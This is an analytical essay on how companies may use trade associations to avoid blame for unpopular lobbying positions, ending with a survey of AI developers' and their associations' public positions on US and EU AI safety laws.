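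A company that louder members drown out isn't buffering, because it isn't using the association to avoid blame. This explanation for the gap is innocent in that sense, although people may still criticise the company for paying its dues. There are at least five other innocent explanations, and each makes predictions that buffering doesn't.

### Staying for the association's other work

Companies join associations for many services at once. Meager (2024) interviewed former sustainability chiefs of three large US technology companies for *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate*. All three said their associations, especially the US Chamber of Commerce, didn't accurately represent their companies' views on climate policy. One explained that a technology company agrees closely with the Chamber on cybersecurity, data privacy and tax. The company's lobbyists would admit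 the disagreement on climate, but didn't think it "outweighs the benefits we get in other areas".

Other companies give similar reasons. According to Shell's *Summary of review findings and actions*, the company values the American Chemistry Council for its work on trade and the handling of chemicals, and the International Air Transport Association for its contacts in aviation. Unilever's *Climate Policy Engagement Review* (2025) explains that the company belonged to the Tennessee Chamber of Commerce & Industry because it made ice cream in Covington.

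If this is why a company stays, it has little reason to hide its disagreement, because it can criticise the association's climate lobbying and still benefit from the tax work. It would probably also reconsider its membership when the other benefits end, as Unilever planned to do in Tennessee after separating from its ice-cream business. A company that is buffering wants the association to promote the unpopular position, so it would have a reason to stay even if the tax work stopped.

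Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, told Meager that the sustainability chief's explanation was a "cop-out". He argued that associations depend on companies' fees, so companies can and should tell them to stop obstructing climate policy. Freed may well be right, but his argument is about whether the company's reason for staying was good enough, not what that reason was. The former chief spoke anonymously, had left the company and called the situation "heartbreaking", so they had little incentive to make excuses for the company. But they may not have known everything the company's lobbyists wanted.

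### Compromise and louder members

The same former chief blamed a few members, typically fossil fuel companies, that are "incredibly motivated and forceful" because climate policy threatens their existence. For other members, climate policy is only a "nice to have". *Lobbying by Trade Associations on EU Climate Policy* (Fagan-Watson, Elliott and Watson, 2015) reports something similar from ten interviews with association staff, campaigners, investors and others. One campaigner said that working groups settle policy details at BusinessEurope, a federation of national business associations, and that the experts in its climate group come mainly from energy-intensive companies. Some of them had been there for years.

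Compromise can also make an association more hostile to regulation than most of its members are. Members who want different laws may find it easier to agree on delaying all of them. Another campaigner told Fagan-Watson and colleagues that associations often make general, "least common denominator" points and that their main job is to prevent things from happening. An association employee said that many heavy-industry associations in Brussels take a more black-and-white view than their member companies.

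If a company lost the argument inside its association, it would ask officials for something different from what the association asks for, even in private. Some members would also support regulation more than the association's compromise does, and others, like the coal company Peabody, would support it less. If companies were instead using the association as a buffer against blame, they would privately want what it wants, and members with unpopular views would keep quiet rather than state them openly as Peabody did.

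### Staff who act without asking

Sometimes members don't know what their association is about to do. In late November 2025, Die Familienunternehmer, a German association of family businesses, announced that it would no longer exclude the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) from its events. Zinnbauer (2025), in *When your business association becomes your biggest reputational risk*, reports that the members who answered journalists' questions said they had known nothing about the decision. The retailers Rossmann and Deichmann and the drinks company Fritz-Kola publicly left. Within days the association reversed the decision and apologised.

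Claiming ignorance was convenient for these companies, and one that had favoured the change might have done the same. But the rapid reversal suggests that few members wanted the position enough to defend it. The case also shows that secrecy is imperfect protection, because it can lead people to blame companies that aren't members. The association has no public list of members, and DW reports that Instagram users threatened to stop buying sweets from Haribo, which then had to explain that it didn't belong.

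Association staff generally deny that they act alone. One told Fagan-Watson and colleagues that "everything starts from meetings with members". But an electricity company's representative said large associations need a strong central staff because they can't canvass thousands of people each time.

If an association's staff acted alone, members should be surprised and object soon, and there should be no record of a committee approving the position. Staff acting alone is a good explanation for a single announcement but a poor one for a position the association has defended for years, since members have had plenty of time to complain.

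### Saving money and effort

A company may agree with its association and see no point in repeating the same argument, especially since policymakers tend to give associations more weight, as Fagan-Watson and colleagues report.

Saving money is the hardest explanation to distinguish from buffering, because in both cases the company favours the position but lets the association argue for it, though for different reasons. A company that is saving money should be about as quiet on popular positions as on unpopular ones. It should also be willing to confirm its view if a journalist asks, since answering costs almost nothing.

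Small companies have the most to gain from sharing costs, but large companies report using associations more. In CDP's climate surveys, 61 percent of all respondents and 77 percent of the world's largest companies said they used associations to lobby on climate policy. Saving money therefore can't be the whole explanation. The figures aren't evidence that companies use associations to avoid blame either, because large companies probably lobby more through every channel.

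### Supporting regulation but not this rule

A company can sincerely want regulation and still dislike a particular bill. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission tried to make companies report climate information, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, took legal action. Its spokesperson told Meager that members were committed to fighting climate change, but that the rule was too broad and went beyond the agency's authority. The airline Lufthansa says it doesn't oppose the EU's sustainable fuel mandate but wants "competition-neutral implementation".

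Others object to which level of government is acting. Shell asked the Texas Oil & Gas Association to support net-zero emissions by 2050, and the association replied that this was a matter for the federal government, not Texas. A company may likewise ask for federal preemption, a national law or rule that overrides state laws on the same subject.

A company with a sincere objection has reason to explain it openly and in detail, because it wants a better rule. Shell does this in *Addressing misalignment*. It supports the aim of California's plan to make all new passenger vehicles zero-emission by 2035, but says under its own name that it shares the Western States Petroleum Association's doubts about whether the plan is feasible.

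Later events can test whether such objections are sincere. If a company says it will oppose a bill unless it is amended, it should drop its opposition once legislators make the changes. If it says that only the national government should regulate, it should support a real national bill. A company has a much weaker claim to favour regulation if its associations oppose state laws because they aren't national and national laws because they are too strict.

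### Departments that don't talk to each other

Large companies may contradict themselves by accident. Dominic Gogol of the We Mean Business Coalition, which promotes corporate climate action, told Meager that a company's board and sustainability team can approve a climate target without its tax team or lobbyists agreeing with it or even hearing about it. Metzger and Moss, in *Who Is Speaking on Climate Policy for Your Company?*, add that a global company may belong to hundreds of associations and send a different employee to each, who may represent only their own department's interests. They recognise that other companies contradict themselves deliberately, to appear supportive while delaying action.

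Unilever is affiliated with about 600 associations. In 2022 it did its first internal review of which issues they worked on for it and which of them were most active on climate policy, so its managers had plausibly not been following them all.

If contradictions between a company and its trade association are accidental, they should occur on popular and unpopular issues alike, and senior managers should correct the important ones when they find out. Once the company has published a list of its disagreements with the association, it can no longer say that nobody had noticed them.

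### Six tests

The predictions suggest six questions, which apply to an oil company or an AI developer alike.

| Question | Answer that points to buffering | Answer that points to an innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company's silence depend on how popular the position is? | Yes, it is quiet on unpopular positions and speaks up on popular ones | No, it is about equally quiet on both |
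| Does the gap grow with public exposure? | Yes, it is wider where customers, staff or investors can punish the company | No, once costs are taken into account |
| Did the company sit on the committee that decided? | Yes, and it supported the position | No, or it was outvoted |
| Does it dissent in public? | No, or only in general terms | Yes, naming the association and the bill |
| Does its private lobbying match the association's line? | Yes | No, it matches what the company says in public |
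| What does it do once told of the gap? | Stays quiet or issues a vague statement | Objects, presses for change, leaves, or explains why it stays |

No single question rules out every innocent explanation. Asking whether a company privately lobbies for its association's position distinguishes buffering from disagreement, but not from saving money, because a company that only wants to save money would also lobby for that position. Asking whether the company speaks up mostly on popular positions distinguishes buffering from saving money, but a company that sincerely holds popular views would do the same. Toenshoff's climate data help answer the questions about popularity and exposure, but not the other four.

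A committee seat shows that a company could have influenced a position and probably knew about it. Transparency International's *Fossil fuel lobbying undermines EU climate policy reforms* reports that the seven largest fossil fuel companies hold 16 of 45 seats on association boards. Those seats make it hard for the companies to claim they didn't know their associations' positions, but don't show how they voted. Ordinary membership is much weaker evidence, because the Union of Concerned Scientists found that many companies, especially smaller ones, didn't feel able to influence their associations' climate positions.

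Public dissent is weak evidence against buffering unless it is specific. The drug company Pfizer has said that "at times we may not completely share the views" of its associations, according to the Center for Public Integrity. A buffering company could publish the same sentence, because it doesn't commit the company to a view on any bill. By contrast, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce publicly backed California's climate disclosure rules while the Chamber's California branch, to which they belonged, fought them. Legislators then knew that the Chamber didn't speak for these members.

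Companies can also record their disagreement without a public dispute. One association told Fagan-Watson and colleagues that its position papers almost always include a footnote naming an organisation that disagrees. In another case, somebody leaked an association's draft letter to campaigners during an internal dispute, and the association never sent the letter. Outsiders who see no dissent may have missed a footnote or an argument that never became public.

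Private lobbying would be the most informative of the six, but outsiders rarely see it. Even meeting records can be ambiguous because, according to campaigners in Brussels, some people represented a company one day and its association the next.

### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how to combine several weak pieces of evidence. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The numbers below are invented.

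Suppose that buffering explains one gap in four, so a given company with a gap has a 25 percent chance of buffering, or odds of 1 to 3. This company has said nothing about a bill that its association opposes. If 80 percent of buffering companies and 50 percent of the others would stay silent, a buffering company is 1.6 times as likely to be silent. The company's silence therefore raises the odds to 1.6 to 3, or a probability of about 35 percent.

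The company's record on other bills shows that it speaks up only when its position is popular. If this is true of 70 percent of buffering companies and 35 percent of innocent ones, it doubles the odds:

$$\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{0.80}{0.50}\times\frac{0.70}{0.35}\approx 1.07$$

Odds of 1.07 to 1 are a probability of about 52 percent, so two suspicious-looking signs have moved the accusation from unlikely to about as likely true as false.

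The calculation assumes that within each group, buffering and innocent, companies that are silent on this bill are no more likely than the others to speak up only on popular positions elsewhere. This is probably false, since a cautious public relations department could cause both signs.

In the extreme case, the critic counts this bill as part of the company's record. Any company that speaks up only on popular positions is then silent on this unpopular one by definition, so its silence adds no evidence beyond the record, and the correct probability is 40 percent, not 52. A critic who lists five symptoms of the same caution may have little more than one piece of evidence.

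The result also depends on what share of all gaps come from buffering, which nobody knows. If the share is one in ten, a gap with the same two signs has a 26 percent chance of coming from buffering, and if it is half, the chance is 76 percent. The known cases of buffering can't be used to estimate this share, because they aren't a random sample.

The strength of the evidence also depends on which innocent explanation is most likely. If the only alternative to buffering is that the company is saving money, almost every company that wasn't buffering would be silent. Silence would then be no evidence of buffering, but speaking up only on popular positions would be strong evidence of it.

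Further evidence can lower the probability that a company is buffering. Suppose a journalist asks about the gap, and the company responds by publicly urging legislators to ignore its association's position on the bill. If 15 percent of buffering companies and 45 percent of innocent ones would do this, the probability falls from 52 percent to 26 percent.

An incriminating email would have a much larger effect. If such an email becomes public for 5 percent of buffering companies and, through a misunderstanding, for 0.1 percent of innocent ones, finding one raises the probability of buffering from 52 percent to 98 percent. Finding none lowers it only to about 50 percent, because no such email becomes public for most buffering companies.

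### What membership reviews have found

Some companies now publish membership reviews, which compare their own positions with those of their associations, and campaigners have encouraged the practice. In a 2019 framework, the World Resources Institute (WRI), a research organisation, asked companies to audit their associations regularly, publish the results, set criteria for leaving, and speak out when an association contradicts them, according to Planet Tracker's *Climate Transition Mismatch* (2024).

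Reviews have become more common among the large emitters that Climate Action 100+, a group of more than 600 investors, presses on climate change. InfluenceMap's *A Review of CA100+ Company Disclosures on Industry Association Lobbying* (2021) found that only 24 of 167 had published one by April 2021. InfluenceMap's *Climate Action 100+ Target Companies and Climate Policy Engagement* (2025) found that by the 2024 assessment, 69 of 165 were reporting on efforts to find and resolve conflicts with their associations.

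Companies that look for conflict usually find some. Axios' *Shell will leave lobbying group in climate policy split* (2019) covers Shell's first review, and Shell's *Results and next steps* gives the figures for 2023. Together with Unilever's reviews, they show how often these two companies found conflict and what they did next:

| Review | Associations reviewed | At least partly in conflict | What the company did |
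|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, 2019 | 19 | 10 | Left one |
| Shell, 2023 | 39 | 10 | Stayed in nine and left one, giving another reason |
| Unilever, 2024 | 27 | 13, and one unclear | Asked associations to change and told one to remove its name |
| Unilever, 2025 | 26 | 8 | Continued to press for change |

In 2019 Shell left American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, a refiners' association that opposed carbon pricing and had not endorsed the Paris Agreement. In 2023 it left the Queensland Resources Council, but said it did so to work through national associations in Australia. InfluenceMap counted nine companies that had left or suspended a membership by April 2021. Staying is more common. According to Meager, at least 37 companies remain members despite saying in public filings that they disagree with their associations.

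Companies that stay usually say they can achieve more from inside. Shell has had limited success. It found conflicts with the American Petroleum Institute, the National Association of Manufacturers and the US Chamber in 2019, 2021 and 2023. It asked all three to state explicit support for net-zero emissions by 2050, and a year after the 2023 review none had done so. Shell reports more progress elsewhere. For example, the Texas association drafted a carbon capture bill that addressed Shell's main concerns, although it didn't pass.

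Unilever's count of conflicts fell from 13 to eight, and seven associations moved from opposing a policy to being neutral or inactive on it. Unilever warns that some of them may not have changed their minds, because the issue may not have come up in legislatures that year.

Companies' reviews of their trade associations probably understate conflicts between their positions and those of the associations. InfluenceMap found that all 24 companies appeared to "cherry-pick" their associations' general statements in favour of climate action and overlook evidence that the associations lobbied against particular policies. The results also depend on how a company defines a conflict. In its 2021 review, Shell didn't automatically count an association's silence on a policy as one, except for the Paris Agreement and carbon pricing. WRI's *6 Ways to Prevent Greenwashing and Risks from Trade Associations*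 says that the oil and gas companies' reviews all contained notable errors because no independent party had conducted them. By 2024, only 1 percent of the companies that InfluenceMap assessed gave a detailed and accurate account of their climate lobbying.

Progress has since stalled. Climate Action 100+ (2025) reports that the share of companies whose associations lobbied in line with the Paris Agreement fell by 2 percent and the quality of North American companies' lobbying disclosures fell by over 20 percent. Gogol told Meager that the earlier improvement was "ultimately" due to investor pressure. If so, companies may disclose less when that pressure weakens, whatever their reasons for belonging to trade associations.

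A review is useful evidence about motive because a company that does nothing afterwards can't blame ignorance or poor coordination. But a company that publishes one may still be buffering. A mild disagreement deep in the review can support the company's deniability while the association carries on, and few customers will read it. InfluenceMap ranked Shell's 2021 review the best of the 24, yet only three years earlier a Shell manager had lamented in an email the loss of the company's "way out". Shell's first review came after that email, so its approach may have changed. Still, what a company asks its associations to do, and how it responds when they refuse, are better evidence of its motive than whether it publishes a review.

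### When motives are mixed

A company can have an innocent reason for joining an association and a different reason for keeping quiet about the association's lobbying. Suppose a retailer joins a business federation for help with tax. Years later, the federation opposes a popular warehouse safety law that would be expensive for the retailer. The retailer's managers are glad that somebody else is fighting the law and decide to say nothing. When a journalist calls, they truthfully explain that they joined because of tax, but this doesn't explain their silence on warehouse safety.

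Whether managers stayed silent to avoid blame depends on what they would have done if the position had been harmless to the company's reputation. If they would have testified against the law themselves, they were avoiding blame, and the case counts as buffering if their silence also reduced the blame. If they would still have left the testimony to the federation to save effort, protection from blame was only a side benefit. Often both reasons contribute and neither would have been enough alone. It is then more accurate to say that blame avoidance played a part than to assign the case to one category.

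Different people in the company may also have different motives. A sustainability team can support a law while the lobbyists are content to see the association defeat it, and both groups can be honest about their views. WRI warns that career lobbyists may feel more loyal to their peers than to their current employer. Accusing "the company" of buffering therefore requires evidence about the motives of the people who decided whether it would speak.

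### Paying for a position without hiding

A company may deserve blame for its trade association's positions even if it isn't using the association to avoid blame. WRI argues that companies become "complicit" when they give money to organisations that work against climate action. This argument applies to any company that knows what its association is doing and continues to support it, whatever its motive.

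Shell's *Climate and Energy Transition Lobbying Report 2025* covers 12 associations with which the company is only partly aligned. National Sustainability News' *Shell’s not so sure* puts Shell's payments to them at between $8 million and $15 million. These payments also fund technical standards, safety programmes and lobbying that Shell agrees with, so it would be wrong to count the whole amount as spending against its stated climate policy.

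Earmarking dues for uncontroversial work wouldn't entirely solve the problem. If a company's money can pay only for tax advice, the association can use other members' money for the disputed campaign. Associations also tell policymakers how many jobs and how much of a market their members account for, so a silent member adds weight to positions it dislikes even if its dues don't fund them.

Defenders of staying reply that leaving may achieve little. Another former sustainability chief told Meager that a company gains some short-term credit by leaving, "but how long is a news cycle?" Apple and several other companies left the US Chamber over climate policy in 2009, and the Chamber was still fighting climate rules 15 years later. But members also pressed it from inside for much of that time, without ending its opposition. The German family businesses got results within days, probably because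 several well-known companies left or protested at once over a decision that few members would defend.

A company that disagrees with its trade association has options between leaving and paying quietly. Unilever told the German Chemical Industry Association, to which it belonged only indirectly, to take Unilever's name off its website. If one of Unilever's associations makes no progress on a conflict within 12 months, the manager who pays the dues has to consider leaving. Unilever may still stay, and reserves the right to disagree publicly. WRI suggests promising an association extra dues if it meets a climate goal, and deducting the same amount from the next payment if it doesn't.

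A company's share of responsibility probably depends on how much it knows, pays, and influences the association, and on whether it has objected in a way that legislators can hear. A small member that joined for insurance and has never seen the association's testimony bears little responsibility. A company that sits on the board, has listed the conflict between its positions and the association's in three successive reviews, and still pays full dues bears more, even if it has been entirely open about doing so. Critics can hold that company responsible for what it funds without proving that it wanted to hide behind the association.

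## What have AI developers and their associations said about safety laws?

Since 2022, lawmakers in Europe, the US Congress and several US states have debated safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI have responded differently, and sometimes the same company has supported one bill and opposed another. Their trade associations have been more consistent, usually opposing state safety bills or asking for weaker ones.

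### Who belongs to which association

TechNet, a national network of technology executives, is the association that comes up most often. It announced Anthropic as a new member together with a payments company, a pet-care marketplace and an investment fund, and OpenAI in another group of four. In the announcement about OpenAI's group, TechNet's president, Linda Moore, said that adding OpenAI and the data company Scale AI strengthened TechNet's position as the leading US organisation working with lawmakers on AI regulation. A new member can therefore add to an association's authority on a subject before commenting on a particular bill.

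Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple were also members by August 2024, according to *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024). The article doesn't mention Microsoft or xAI, but its list of members is incomplete, so they may have belonged too.

Some of these members also belong to other associations. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks and tracks developers' policy positions, links Meta to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the New York group Tech:NYC, and the AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI. Another public tracker lists Google as a member of CCIA and Tech:NYC, and Microsoft as a member of Tech:NYC.

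Companies can leave associations, so a membership list from 2024 doesn't prove that a company was still a member in 2026. If OpenAI or Anthropic had left TechNet by then, a disagreement with it over a 2026 bill would not be a position gap.

### Europe's AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, and its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high risk. In 2022 OpenAI repeatedly argued to European officials that its general-purpose systems shouldn't be in that class, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts*. Some amendments OpenAI proposed appeared in the text the European Parliament approved in June 2023.

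Time magazine used freedom of information requests to obtain documents about OpenAI's lobbying in the E.U. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, contrasted the documents with OpenAI's public calls for stronger guardrails. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just spent a month touring world capitals to argue for global regulation of AI.

Google and Meta wanted lighter rules too. The Future of Life Institute records that Google argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead of the underlying models, while Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems, whose code and parameters anyone can download. The institute lists no public stance for xAI and marks Anthropic as "N/A". According to the other tracker, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta all lobbied against the act's AI safety provisions.

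OpenAI did this lobbying itself rather than through an association, and what it told officials differed from what it told the public. The two messages don't strictly contradict each other, but anyone who heard only Altman's speeches would have had little idea what OpenAI was asking for in Brussels.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model wouldn't cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, be able to shut it down in an emergency, and hire an outside auditor. If a model caused serious harm, the penalty for a first offence could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's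 *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed SB 1047.

TechNet opposed SB 1047. Together with other associations, it argued that AI safety was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level" and that California should wait for national standards. Lovely points out that Republicans had promised to block meaningful federal legislation and to reverse the executive order that was supposed to produce those standards.

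The four AI developers in TechNet took different positions. Google and Meta opposed the bill openly. OpenAI said nothing in public until mid-August, when a spokeswoman came out against the bill in the New York Times. OpenAI told Wiener that serious AI risks were matters of national security, which the federal government should regulate.

Anthropic published a letter offering to support the bill if Wiener changed it. The bill as written would have let the state act before any harm occurred. Anthropic instead wanted developers to write their own safety plans, and to share liability for a catastrophe if a plan's failure to meet best practice contributed to it. Safety groups were disappointed because they had expected Anthropic to welcome more oversight. Wiener said he was positive about most of the proposals but reluctant to give up enforcement before harm. The Future of Life Institute records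 that after Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cautiously supported it, saying its benefits likely outweighed its costs.

A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but would prefer a national law. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill in a post on X.

Lovely wrote that some companies were "letting trade associations speak for them". OpenAI's early silence fits this description best, because TechNet was already making much the same argument for federal regulation that OpenAI later made itself. But OpenAI publicly opposed the bill before the state Assembly voted on it, when doing so could make a difference and would attract attention. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

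### A ten-year ban on state laws

In 2025 Congress considered a provision in President Trump's tax bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, although no national AI safety law existed to replace them.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported that in the fight over this ban, companies "largely deferred to trade associations," including the US Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS, a technology and telecommunications group. The Chamber supported the ban as a way to end "confusing" state and local rules.

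The companies' general views were still public. Fred Humphries, who heads Microsoft's US government affairs, warned in the same article against 50 states taking 50 conflicting approaches to AI safety. Bloomberg Government also described the ban as a top priority for Meta. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and Meta supported preemption in 2025, and Google called for federal leadership and warned that state rules could hinder innovation. Anthropic opposed preemption, and Amodei argued that states should keep the power to set transparency and safety standards.

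The associations therefore did most of the lobbying for a position that several companies had already taken in their own names. Bloomberg Government doesn't explain why the companies deferred to them. Critics of the ban included officials in all 50 states and dozens of advocacy groups, so companies had reason to avoid being publicly linked to it. A simpler reason to work through associations is that most of the industry agreed.

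Congress rejected the ban, and a later attempt to attach preemption to defence legislation also failed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

### California's SB 53

In 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, a much narrower bill. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but doesn't set a standard for how well they must do either. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, but all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. The bill also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

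The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the registered positions on 11 September, shortly before the final vote:

| Registered position | Companies and associations |
|---|---|
| Support | Anthropic |
| Oppose unless amended | TechNet, CCIA, California Chamber of Commerce, Insights Association |
| Oppose | Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Consumer Technology Association, Business Software Association, Los Angeles County Business Federation |

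Dozens of advocacy groups, unions and others also registered support. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI don't appear on any of the lists.

The committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions since the latest amendments. This warning applies less to TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber, because their joint letter discusses the 5 September version. They thanked Wiener for his improvements but still wanted lower penalties, 60 days to correct violations, stronger protection for trade secrets and no special whistleblower rules for AI companies.

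They also objected that the bill focused on large developers, when a small company could build an equally dangerous model. But Anthropic, in its own letter to the legislature, praised the exemptions for smaller companies, which it said "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". Extending the bill to smaller companies would have closed a loophole, but it would also have given many more companies a reason to fight the bill. We can't tell from the associations' letter which of these effects their members wanted.

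OpenAI wrote to Newsom while SB 53 was pending. It urged California to "harmonize" its rules with federal and global ones, and warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". The letter didn't mention the bill by name, according to the news report *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*.

Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. Meta, which had praised the bill after it passed the legislature, called the law "a positive step", KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports. Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, also welcomed it, but said federal standards were still essential to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

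Much less is known about what the companies asked for in private. Late amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Wiener's communications director said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Wiener's office wouldn't say who had asked for which changes.

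The San Francisco Public Press also requested the legislature's records. It received letters to committees but no direct communications with Wiener, according to its article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. California's open records law for the legislature exempts lawmakers' correspondence, so a request like the one Time made in Brussels can't reveal much in Sacramento.

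The San Francisco Public Press (2026) found in state lobbying records that Anthropic spent $200,000 trying to influence the bill it endorsed. The amount doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted a stronger bill, a weaker one or just one that would pass. Spending figures for any other company that took part in discussions of the bill would have the same limitation.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and it was stricter than SB 53. For example, a developer couldn't release a model if its own tests showed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In polls, 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

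Associations led the public opposition to New York's RAISE Act. On 12 May 2025, CCIA, NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and five other groups, but not TechNet, sent legislators a joint letter, the R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). They objected to annual independent audits, to liability for what other people do with a model, and to New York effectively becoming a national regulator.

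Several groups also wrote separately. CCIA (2025) argued that liability for third parties threatened open-source development in particular. The AI Alliance (2025) warned that the bill would probably amount to a ban on releasing large open-source models in New York. Tech:NYC (2025) called the RAISE Act and several other bills well-intentioned, but said they would "squander our state’s position as a leader in AI". That autumn NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the act.

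The AI Alliance later bought advertisements against New York's AI safety bill. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025), an investigation for The Verge, put their cost at between $17,000 and $25,000 over about a month. The advertisements may have reached more than two million people. The Alliance's members include universities as well as companies such as Meta, so the campaign linked universities to a position that some of them may never have discussed.

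Other campaigns were larger. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, attacked Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly. The committee isn't a trade association, and Brockman's donation doesn't establish OpenAI's position on the bill.

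The companies themselves said much less. The Future of Life Institute lists "N/A" for OpenAI and Anthropic and no public stance for xAI, though the other tracker notes that Clark criticized the bill. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, names the act as a business risk in its filings, according to The American Prospect, but that is a warning to investors about a possible cost, not a policy position.

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lobbied directly. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that they concentrated their New York lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act. It's therefore unlikely that either company was indifferent and left the subject to its associations, but what they asked for isn't known.

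Bores told Transformer that he had sent two drafts to the leading AI companies before introducing the bill, and that some groups responded with "very substantive engagement". He complained mainly about Californian venture capital firms, which he said declined to comment on the drafts and then spent heavily to defeat the bill. He didn't say which developers had asked for which changes.

Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators rewrite it. The new version dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and the requirement for detailed safety standards, a person familiar with the negotiations told Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). The San Francisco Public Press found that the new version also cut the penalties by 90 percent and copied large parts of SB 53 almost word for word.

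### Illinois in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic openly took opposite sides on an Illinois bill, SB 3444, in April 2026. The bill would shield frontier developers that publish a safety plan from liability for catastrophes, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic, whose opposition Wired had revealed, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and backed a rival bill on safety plans and child protection.

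A law professor told Munis that the approach OpenAI favoured was "pretty indefensible". OpenAI defended the approach under its own name, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI also cited its work with lawmakers in California and New York to pass safety frameworks, although it hadn't registered support for SB 53.

A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic were on the same side. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that both testified for SB 315, which resembled the California and New York laws but added annual audits by outsiders. At a hearing on 20 May, Ninia Linero of TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. By then the sponsor had clarified who could carry out the audits and what they should cover,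 partly on Anthropic's recommendation.

Other associations were more hostile. NetChoice's *NC Testimony opposing Illinois SB 315* (2026) asked a legislative committee to oppose the bill, or at least to remove the audits. It argued that compliance costs would fall hardest on startups, but the bill's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

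Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. The audits are fairly modest because they check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, not whether the framework is adequate.

This is the clearest disagreement between AI developers and TechNet since SB 53, and on this bill it involved two developers that had been TechNet members in 2024. Legislators could hear both views at public hearings, so they had no reason to think that OpenAI or Anthropic shared TechNet's objections to the audits.

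### Massachusetts and Congress

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate took up a stricter proposal, which would make developers hire independent evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic supported it and sponsored a poll on the subject, in which 65 percent of respondents were more concerned about AI's dangers and 16 percent were more excited about its benefits, according to State House News Service's *Poll* (2026). Companies have little reason to publicise polls that go against them, but Anthropic was named as the sponsor of this one.

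OpenAI and Google opposed the Massachusetts proposal, The Information reported in September in *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. In August, OpenAI's policy executives sent lawmakers letters that warned against "fragmented oversight" and suggested that the state require annual audits similar to those in Illinois, according to PYMNTS.

OpenAI was therefore recommending the kind of audit that TechNet had criticised in May. It was also using the Illinois law to argue against stricter rules elsewhere. Both are consistent with OpenAI's repeated requests for one moderate national standard. In early September a committee of legislators from both chambers was still working on the final text.

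Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have published a discussion draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act. TechNet welcomed it as a chance to set "clear national rules" and avoid conflicting state laws, but neither endorsed nor opposed it. An association might reasonably wait for a finished bill before taking a position. TechNet's response to that bill will be more informative, since it has argued since 2024 that AI safety belongs at the federal level.

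### The record by company

The next table lists separately each company's public statements, what is known of its direct lobbying, and its associations' statements. An asterisk marks positions that TechNet took after August 2024, a period for which its membership is less certain.

| Company | Own public position | Known direct lobbying | Associations' positions |
|---|---|---|---|
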